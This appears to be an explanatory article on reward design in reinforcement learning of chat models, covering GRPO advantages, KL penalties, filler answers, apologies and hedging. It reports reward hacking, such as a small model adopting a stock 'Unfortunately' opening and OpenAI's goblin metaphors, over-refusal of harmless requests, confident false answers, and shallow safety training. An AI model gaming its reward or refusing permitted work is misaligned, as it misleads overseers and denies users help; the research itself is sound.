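# Filler answers and reward design in reinforcement learning of instruction-tuned language models

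## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning work

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward design means deciding what to reward and how much. A recurring difficulty in designing rewards for language models that answer as assistants is filler, which is output that does not attempt the task, such as an apology, a placeholder, or a true but uninformative statement.

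Take a prompt that asks for the date 7 March 1994 in the form year-month-day, with two digits each for the month and the day. A model might return any of these:

- 1994-03-07
- 1994-3-7
- I'm sorry, but I'm not able to help with that date.
- Sure, here is the date in the format you asked for:

The first output is exact. The second names the right day and fails a strict comparison only because it lacks two zeros. The third is an apology. The fourth is a stock preamble with no answer after it. Most people could easily rank the four, but a training program has only the numbers that the reward assigns. The subject here is how different rewards rank such outputs and what a model learns from the ranking.

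### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, so when given a question, it continues the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

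Supervised instruction tuning produces most of that change. Developers collect example requests with good replies, mark each turn with special tokens so that the model can tell the user's text from its own, and continue training with the same next-token objective. They usually exclude the request from the loss, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*. The model learns to imitate the reference reply token by token. The loss rises when the model gives low probability to the next reference token, but it doesn't measure whether the reply as a whole would be right. For example, a date with one wrong digit and a date with a harmless change of punctuation each differ from the reference in one place.

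Preference training scores whole replies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the method that became standard and used it to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and then had people rank several of its outputs for the same prompt. They used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, with that number as the reward.

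A reward model of this kind usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If replies a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a judge prefers a is

σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first, and if the first scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Lambert illustrates a preference pair with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen one mentions Rayleigh scattering, and the rejected one ends with "it's basically just physics". Nothing in the rejected reply is exactly false, but it has almost no content, and a reward model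 will give such sentences lower scores only if the people who supplied the comparisons rejected enough of them.

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a learned reward model. Lambert and his colleagues named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their work on Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models from 2024. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the reward in its usual form, as 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on how the program tests equivalence. If the reference answer gives the same date in another format, a program that compares strings rejects 1994-3-7, while one that parses the dates first accepts it.

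Not every model goes through these stages in this order. Lambert describes recent recipes that use many rounds of training and merge several specialised models at the end. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite extreme, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no supervised stage.

### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The training program samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, which is roughly what the policy could expect to earn on that prompt. The difference is the advantage. Then the program changes the model's parameters:

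change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(output | prompt)

Here π(output | prompt) is the probability the policy gives the output, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, but it reduces the noise, which matters a great deal in practice when most rewards are 0 or 1.

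The update uses only the outputs that the policy sampled. Liu and colleagues point out that if a model never produces a correct answer to a question, reinforcement learning has no reward signal to improve it on that question. A negative advantage makes a wrong answer less likely but does not specify what should replace it. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that the wrong answer loses must go to other outputs. In the simplest case, they share it in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so an apology that was common gains more than a correct answer that was rare.

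When each output gets a single score, every token in it usually gets the same advantage. Suppose a lenient checker finds the correct date in "Sure, here is the date: 1994-03-07" and rewards the output. The update then makes the preamble more likely along with the date, although the preamble did not contribute to the reward.

### The GRPO advantage

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns it with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt (64 of them in that work) and compares them with each other. It keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to push an output's probability further once it has moved a set fraction away from its value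 at sampling time. The advantage of output i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group.

Suppose that a group has eight outputs, of which one earns a reward r above zero and seven earn nothing. The mean is r/8. The standard deviation is r√7/8, or about 0.33r. The successful output is 7r/8 above the mean, so its advantage is √7, about +2.65. Each of the others is r/8 below the mean and gets −1/√7, about −0.38. The r has cancelled. It makes no difference whether the reward was 1, 100 or 0.01. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gives +2.47 and −0.35, again for every r.)

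Standardisation keeps the ranking of rewards within a group but discards their scale and zero point, so rewards of 10 and 9 act exactly like rewards of 1 and 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator for stability, which preserves a little of the scale, but this matters only when the rewards in a group are almost identical. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when all the rewards are identical, for example because all eight outputs fail a pass-or-fail test, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

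A designer might pay an apology 0.01, thinking that so small a sum cannot matter beside the 1 for a right answer. In a group where one output is an apology and the other seven earn nothing, that apology gets +2.65, the full push that a lone correct answer would have had. The company an output keeps decides how strongly training reinforces it, as a near miss worth 0.5 shows:

| Rewards in a group of eight | Exact answer | Near miss | Each other output |
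|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 1, all others 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Exact 1, near miss 0.5, six others 0 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| No exact answer, near miss 0.5, seven others 0 | none sampled | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, whose rewards are nearly all alike and so have a small standard deviation. When one of eight samples succeeds, the division multiplies each deviation from the mean by about 3, compared with 2 when four succeed. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. Lambert sees a drawback in this, since the model may learn most from questions on which only a few samples succeed, and those questions lose weight. The choice also affects partial rewards. Without the division, a lone reward of 1 in a group of eight gives an advantage of +0.875 and a lone reward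 of 0.01 gives +0.00875, so a small reward stays small relative to the rest of the batch. With the division, both would give the same advantage.

Liu and colleagues also criticise GRPO for dividing each output's contribution by its length. Among outputs with a negative advantage, longer ones are penalised less per token, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. When neither receives any reward, a ten-word apology is therefore discouraged more strongly per token than a rambling five-hundred-word failure. But if even a small reward puts the apology above the group mean, its tokens are reinforced more strongly because it is short.

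### The KL penalty

The reward is seldom the whole objective. Many training runs also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, and maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the starting model's, averaged over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves less room to increase reward.

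The penalty for making an output more likely depends on how likely it was in the starting model. Suppose the starting model apologises in 40% of its samples for some prompt, and training raises this to 80% while everything else shrinks in proportion. The divergence is then about 0.33. Raising an exact answer from 0.1% to 80% gives a divergence of about 5.0, fifteen times as much. The penalty is therefore smaller for reinforcing what the instruction-tuned model already did often, including stock phrases if it often used them.

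The effect of scaling the rewards depends on where the penalty enters the calculation. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to them, unless the software rescales the rewards afterwards. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, standardises the rewards first and adds the penalty to the loss separately, so scaling the rewards doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty, and only β does.

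Developers do not always use the penalty. Liu and colleagues set β to zero, reasoning that the penalty mainly serves to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker has no such limits. Lambert also reports that many reasoning runs omit the penalty. The argument is sound if the checker judges every text correctly, but weaker if a stock phrase can satisfy it. In that case the policy can raise its reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, and without the penalty nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

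### Near misses, filler and abstention

These methods all assume that the reward is already defined, but it has to differ between some cases that are harder to tell apart than the date example suggests.

Whether an answer counts as a near miss or a plain error depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose the correct string is 1994-03-07. The answers 1994-3-7 and 1994-07-03 are each two single-character edits away from it, so a reward based on edit distance scores them equally, even though the first is the right date in the wrong format and the second swaps the month and day, giving a date almost four months later. A designer who wants to give near misses partial credit, a reward between failure and full success, has to decide which kind of closeness should earn it. Partial credit is a form of reward shaping, which adds guidance beyond the final pass or fail. Only some forms of shaping, notably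 potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

Filler is text given in place of an answer, whereas padding is unnecessary text that accompanies one. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the faults that remained in InstructGPT. A reply that discusses the variety of date formats for three sentences and then gives 1994-03-07 is tiresome, but it completes the task. Without the date, the same reply would be filler, even if every sentence in it were true. Similarly, a preamble is harmless before an answer but is filler if no answer follows.

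Abstention, an explicit statement that the model does not know or will not answer, is harder to classify because whether it is filler depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of a nineteenth-century parish clerk who appears nowhere in the training data. Any date the model writes is a guess and almost certainly wrong, so "I don't know" is more useful. The same words in reply to the formatting prompt are filler, because the model could have answered. The abstention alone is not enough to determine what the model would otherwise have written. A designer can estimate this, for instance by sampling the prompt several more times and counting the correct answers, but the estimate goes out of date during training because the model may learn to answer questions on which it was initially right to abstain.

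## Where preambles and apologies come from

Base models seldom use stock phrases the way an assistant does. Instruction tuning introduces these phrases, and researchers can see where they enter a reply by comparing a base model with its tuned version. Stock phrases that are already common when reinforcement learning starts have an advantage over correct answers that are rare.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

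Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, recorded a tuned model's reply to a question, taking the most probable token at every position. For each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply up to that point, then ranked every possible next token by the probability the base model assigned to it. They called the position unshifted if the tuned model's token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower, meaning that the base model would have been unlikely to write that token.

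Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly higher than the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "Here" (as in "Here are some"), "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog", the first piece of "apologize". Most factual content was at positions that were not shifted. In a reply about dogs, for example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were at unshifted positions, and the base model could produce the answer fluently once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

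In two of the three pairs, the tuned model had only supervised tuning, and its shifted words were much the same as those in the pair that included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Imitation is therefore enough to produce preambles. One of these two models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so some of what it imitated resulted from ChatGPT's preference training.

A small share of shifted positions can still decide whether the rest of a reply is an answer or an apology. Suppose a tuned model answers the date prompt with "Sure, here is the date: 1994-03-07". The base model might rank "Sure" fortieth as a first token, but after "Sure, here is the", "date" is an obvious continuation. Only one position is shifted, yet without that token the base model might have written something quite different. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the tuned model's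 reply up to that point, which partly explains why the difference between the two models shrank along the reply. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice had an average rank better than five in the base model's list.

Lin and colleagues also tried to produce the assistant style without further training, by giving a base model a system prompt and three fixed example exchanges. The example replies opened by affirming the user's question and closed with a summary and safety disclaimers. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or surpassed their tuned counterparts, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. The researchers had restyled the examples because people often disliked plainer replies, even ones with no factual errors. So people's taste for courteous, structured replies can introduce preambles before any reward model exists.

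*Nudging* (2024) used much the same method to repeat the 2023 comparison on three other models, Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b. A low probability on the base model's top token was a good predictor of where the tuned model would choose a different one. This probability measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer. A model can reliably answer that the capital of France is Paris and still give similar probabilities to "Paris", "The" and "It" as the first word. Openings are uncertain in this sense even for easy questions, and tuning makes the model open with a stock phrase.

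*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a few such words affect the text that follows. Whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model gave its top choice for the next word a low probability, a much smaller tuned model supplied that one word. These insertions narrowed the large model's range of continuations to roughly that of a tuned model. A preamble therefore influences the text after it, and removing it from the training data or the prompt may change more than the first line.

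*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was close to zero at most token positions, often at more than 80% of them and in some cases at more than 98%. Supervised tuning changed the distributions at more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the ranking method of Lin and colleagues to reasoning and mathematics tasks and likewise found much smaller shifts after GRPO than after supervised tuning. The shifts from supervised tuning seemed to concern content and presentation as well as reasoning. If this holds generally, a preamble introduced by supervised tuning may well survive reinforcement learning, unless the reward depends on it. Sparse changes can still be large, however. With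 the less constrained of the training methods in *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning overrode even tokens to which the base model had given a probability close to 1.

These results are part of a longer dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that tuning mainly selects a format for talking to users. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much further training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change in chat models is stylistic but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

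*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague terms with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when given a model's weights. This length includes any training data or extra weights that the program contains. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to strong performance. Reaching the best performance of a model that has only had pre-training can take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cuts this by several orders of magnitude. On this definition, tuning can be superficial because it adds little information, yet still make a great practical difference. Adding an opening phrase would take about as little information as any change a developer could make in this way.

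### Refusals in the first few tokens

Apologies entered chat models partly through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 330 such requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

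They then gave the corresponding base models, which had no safety training, the start of a refusal and let them continue. Without that opening, the Llama base model produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who write those words seldom go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model has learned that pattern. Training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening tokens while leaving the rest of the distribution unchanged.

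Qi and colleagues gave each tuned model and its base version harmful replies to the same requests and measured the KL divergence between the two models at each token position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which suggests that training had mainly changed how replies begin. They argue that in supervised tuning the model imitates human examples, and nobody naturally writes a reply that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all the sampled replies begin with a refusal, the model almost never produces one that goes wrong later on, so it receives hardly any penalty there.

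Later methods can also affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version and measured how much each lowered the probability of unsafe text. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version, on the paper's scale. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined the tokens that a base model still favoured more than a tuned model did when responding to harmful requests. These were mostly formatting, punctuation and structural tokens, at both early and later positions. The paper compared a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 tuned model, so some of the differences may reflect the different releases. Still, the result suggests that safety training affects style beyond the opening apology.

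The same shortcut helps explain why early chat models refused too much. If training attaches "I cannot" to requests that look dangerous, a harmless request with a dangerous-looking word can trigger the same opening, and the rest of the refusal follows. Llama-2-Chat became known for this kind of filler, declining questions such as how to kill a process on a computer.

### A default signal for "can't answer"

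Safety training does not explain an apology in reply to a harmless question about a stranger. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this case from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, are active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which features raised or lowered the activity of others and so affected the next token. Because the tracing describes the second network, they checked it by changing the activity of features in the original model and observing what it wrote.

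One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name that the model did not recognise. When they used the model as a plain text predictor and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing in the chat format and requested a one-word answer, it replied with two sentences that began "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". Lindsey and colleagues describe how the chat reply comes about:

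1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently for any question at all.
2. The name activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Meanwhile the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. For Batkin they are the weaker influence, and the reply opens with an apology.
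4. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" groups, and the model writes "Basketball".

This model declines by default, and recognition switches that default off. Anthropic called the result counter-intuitive in its summary for general readers. One might expect a model to answer by default and decline only after detecting that it lacks the information.

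The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this description. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the apology disappeared and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes wrote words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

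The model can also recognise a name without having the answer to a question about it. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it apologised. In the Karpathy case, some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to prevent the apology, although the model had no suitable paper to offer.

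How far this applies to other models is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, that the published cases are successes, and that the stand-in network does not model how attention moves information between tokens. Evidence from another family of models supports the finding about recognition. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a related technique to find directions in a model's internal activity that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports such features in Google's small Gemma model and tests them in more than one language. In Arabic, the recognition features still affected the model's output, but the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, so the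 signal did not guarantee a correct fact, as with Karpathy.

The claim that declining is the default rests more heavily on the one Claude model. In support, Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries only on pre-training text, which suggests that refusals form during tuning, though they were writing about harmful requests. But tuning doesn't always build something new. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its tuned version to see how a user's stated opinion sways an answer. The components responsible were already in the base model, and tuning amplified them while leaving the retrieval of answers almost unchanged. So a tuned model may be able to retrieve an answer as well as its base version and still fail to give it because another signal has become stronger.

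### Imitating answers and refusals

Lindsey and colleagues trace guessing to pre-training, which rewards plausible continuations, and say that tuning then trains the assistant not to guess. Whether tuning succeeds depends on the example replies. The people who write these replies know different things than the model does, and supervised training gives the model no indication of where their knowledge differs from its own.

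Suppose a parish clerk's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, and a contractor looks it up in a register and writes a reply with the correct date. The loss falls as the model gives that date a higher probability, which can happen in two ways. The model can memorise the clerk's birthday, which helps with one clerk, or it can become more likely to state a date after a name it does not recognise, which lowers the loss on every example of this kind. If the tuning data contain thousands of such replies, the model learns to guess dates confidently for unfamiliar people, even if every date in the data is correct.

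Refusal examples can also teach a model to decline questions it could have answered. Suppose a contractor doesn't know when a treaty was signed and writes "I don't know", although the date appeared many times in the pre-training data. Many such examples teach the model to answer with filler, declining even when its recognition of the subject is strong.

If a model can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones but cannot predict which questions within each group the contractors declined, its training loss is lowest when it declines questions in each group as often as the examples do. For example, if contractors declined 50 of 1,000 familiar questions and answered 800 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the model learns to decline 5% of familiar questions and guess at 80% of unfamiliar ones.

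Even with perfectly chosen examples, a poor recognition signal causes both errors. Suppose the signal comes on for 90% of the questions a model can answer and 20% of those it cannot, and the model answers only when the signal is on. It will apologise instead of answering 10% of the questions it could have answered, and guess at 20% of those it could not. The Karpathy question is an example of the second error. Making the model more likely to answer reduces the first error but increases the second, so a developer who trains against apologies alone should expect more guesses.

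The obvious fix is to write "I don't know" only in examples where most of the model's own sampled answers are wrong, although these labels soon go out of date. The argument also assumes that the model generalises from its examples by using a signal of its own knowledge, when it could be relying on surface features such as the topic or phrasing of a question. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a trained model can have such a signal, but Lindsey and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their work does not show which training examples produced it.

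### Why models hedge too little and apologise too much

Preference training could correct a model that guesses if people preferred "I think it's Nouakchott" to a flat statement whenever the answer was doubtful. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that a publicly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project favored plain statements over hedged ones. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses worded using 30 phrases that language models often produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, wording that stressed confidence ("I'm 100% certain") scored 0.82, and hedged wording ("I'm not sure, maybe") scored −1.86.

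The reward model scored the average plain statement 5.89 points above the average hedge, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 99.7% chance that a judge prefers the plain one. But in the comparison data behind the reward model, people preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, and hedged wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild human preference, perhaps because the test used bare phrases that gave it little else to score. People did not prefer confident wording to plain wording, so Zhou and colleagues describe the bias as against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

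The models' own behaviour is consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised tuning, and one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first two used more hedges than confident phrases, and the third did the reverse. Across nine chat models tested in 2023, confidently worded answers to four-way multiple-choice questions were right only 53% of the time, where chance gives 25%. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, so the hedges were informative. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones. Dropping hedges therefore makes a model sound confident even if it never says that it is. These findings come from one reward model and from older chat models, so the sizes of the effects may differ today.

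Models can apologise too often despite a bias against uncertain language, because apologies and hedges arise at different points in a reply and from different comparisons. An apology usually replaces the answer, and the model makes that choice at the first token, where safety training and the default "can't answer" signal influence it. In safety data the alternative is often a harmful reply, and annotators are right to prefer the apology. Hedges accompany answers, so an annotator may be comparing two replies that both name Nouakchott, and unless someone checks the facts, the one without "I'm not sure" looks better. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison can score apologies well on prompts that look risky or unfamiliar, and score hedges badly on all prompts.

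The two Claude replies about research papers fit this pattern. The model apologised when asked about Josh Batson and made a false statement without hedging when asked about Andrej Karpathy. It did not, in either case, offer a paper and say that it was unsure. Lindsey and colleagues remark that a plausible guess is to be expected once a model has committed to an answer. A hedged answer would have been the most useful reply to the Karpathy question, but a reward like the one that Zhou and colleagues measured would discourage it. No experiment described here varies hedges and apologies together, so this explanation remains an inference from separate results.

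Penalising uncertainty is probably a poor way to reduce filler. An answer that begins "I think" still gives the user something to check. A reward that deducts points for every expression of doubt may remove "I think" from useful answers but leave apologies that contain no answer.

### How training spreads a stock phrase

A phrase that is rare at the start of training can become common if the reward consistently favours it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, observed an extreme case while testing whether a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity could make preference-trained models more honest. Their data paired truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompt. The detector flagged suspicious replies, simulated labellers used the flags to help them choose between the two replies, and a reward model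 learned from their choices. The team then trained the policy with a method related to GRPO.

Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for reward hacking by asking GPT-4o to examine batches of the finished models' replies for odd text and repeated patterns. In the Llama models' replies, it found only formulaic closings and openings such as "Certainly". Nearly all replies from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model from the other family they tested, began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". Many of these replies were truthful. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the content.

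The word "unfortunately" probably comes from the data. The prompts contain sensitive information, and in the paper's printed example, the truthful reply has to tell an activist that her personal details may have leaked. "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin such a disclosure, so a reward model that learns to favour disclosures can easily come to favour the word too. Every token in a sampled reply normally gets the same advantage, so the policy update then reinforces the word together with the disclosure. This is a conjecture, and the model may have picked up part of the habit in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, when it imitated the preferred replies.

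A limit on KL divergence does little to prevent this. The team held the divergence from the starting policy near 0.15. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in such software, a 50-token reply can diverge by a total of 7.5. Raising the probability of one opening from about 1 in 1,800 to near certainty adds about 7.5, the natural logarithm of 1,800. A policy can therefore use a fixed opening in every reply and stay within its limit, provided it changes little else.

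The Qwen model's openings were still preambles, since real content usually followed them. But they made the replies monotonous and weakened the link between the reward and the truthfulness the developers wanted to encourage.

A second case, from a commercial product, involves a word unrelated to the task. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and the company then noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it.

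To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal that stood out was designed to encourage the Nerdy style, and it gave higher scores to the outputs with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which a goblin metaphor can provide, but OpenAI's account does not explain why the reward favoured these creatures over other kinds of playfulness.

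This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the instructions. The parameters are shared, so an update that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. OpenAI also describes a loop through the training data. The reward made the word more frequent in sampled outputs, developers reused some of those outputs as examples for supervised tuning, and the next round of training began with a model that was already more likely to use it. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

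The evidence for the reward signal is fairly direct, since OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks. The evidence for transfer is weaker because it rests on two curves rising together, and OpenAI reports no run in which it removed only the reward. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's account of its own models.

Once a phrase has entered the training data, removing the reward is not enough to get rid of it. In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words from its data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy setting. For Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant"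 to the user's query. The software developer Willison (2026) published the instruction.

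## An exact-match reward that scores apologies and near misses alike

An exact-match reward gives 1 to an output identical to the reference answer and 0 to anything else. For the date prompt, 1994-03-07 gets 1, while the near miss 1994-3-7, the apology and the preamble with no date all get 0. When no output in a group is exact, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from those answers. When one output is exact, the near miss and the apology get the same negative advantage.

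### All-wrong groups

*Beyond Variance* (2026) uses a negative reward for wrong answers and shows that the size of the penalty makes no difference when every answer in a group is wrong, because the group's mean reward falls by the same amount as each answer's reward.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G outputs is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G:

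| Success rate p | All-wrong groups, G = 8 | All-wrong groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a success rate of 1%, about one in 13 groups of eight contains a success. Larger groups help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Groups whose outputs are all right also have zero advantages, so the total share of groups with zero advantages is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. They found that 44% of the problems would produce no reward-driven update with groups of eight, and 17% would produce none with groups of 64. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%.

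The share can be higher when the problems are hard. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of its training steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the other steps had a mean reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

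*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO over many checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct output and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that problems with no correct output caused the weaker version's lower performance, since a weaker model will also have more of them.

An all-wrong group can still change the model if the objective includes a KL penalty. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty has its own gradient, which remains when the advantages are zero. That gradient pulls the policy back towards the starting model. If the starting model often apologised for some prompt, and training on other prompts has since made the apology rarer, an all-wrong group on that prompt will tend to make it more common again.

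### The same penalty for every failure

In a group with k successes among G outputs, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, stress that these values depend only on the two counts and not on what the outputs contain. For a group of eight they are:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation of rewards |
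|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
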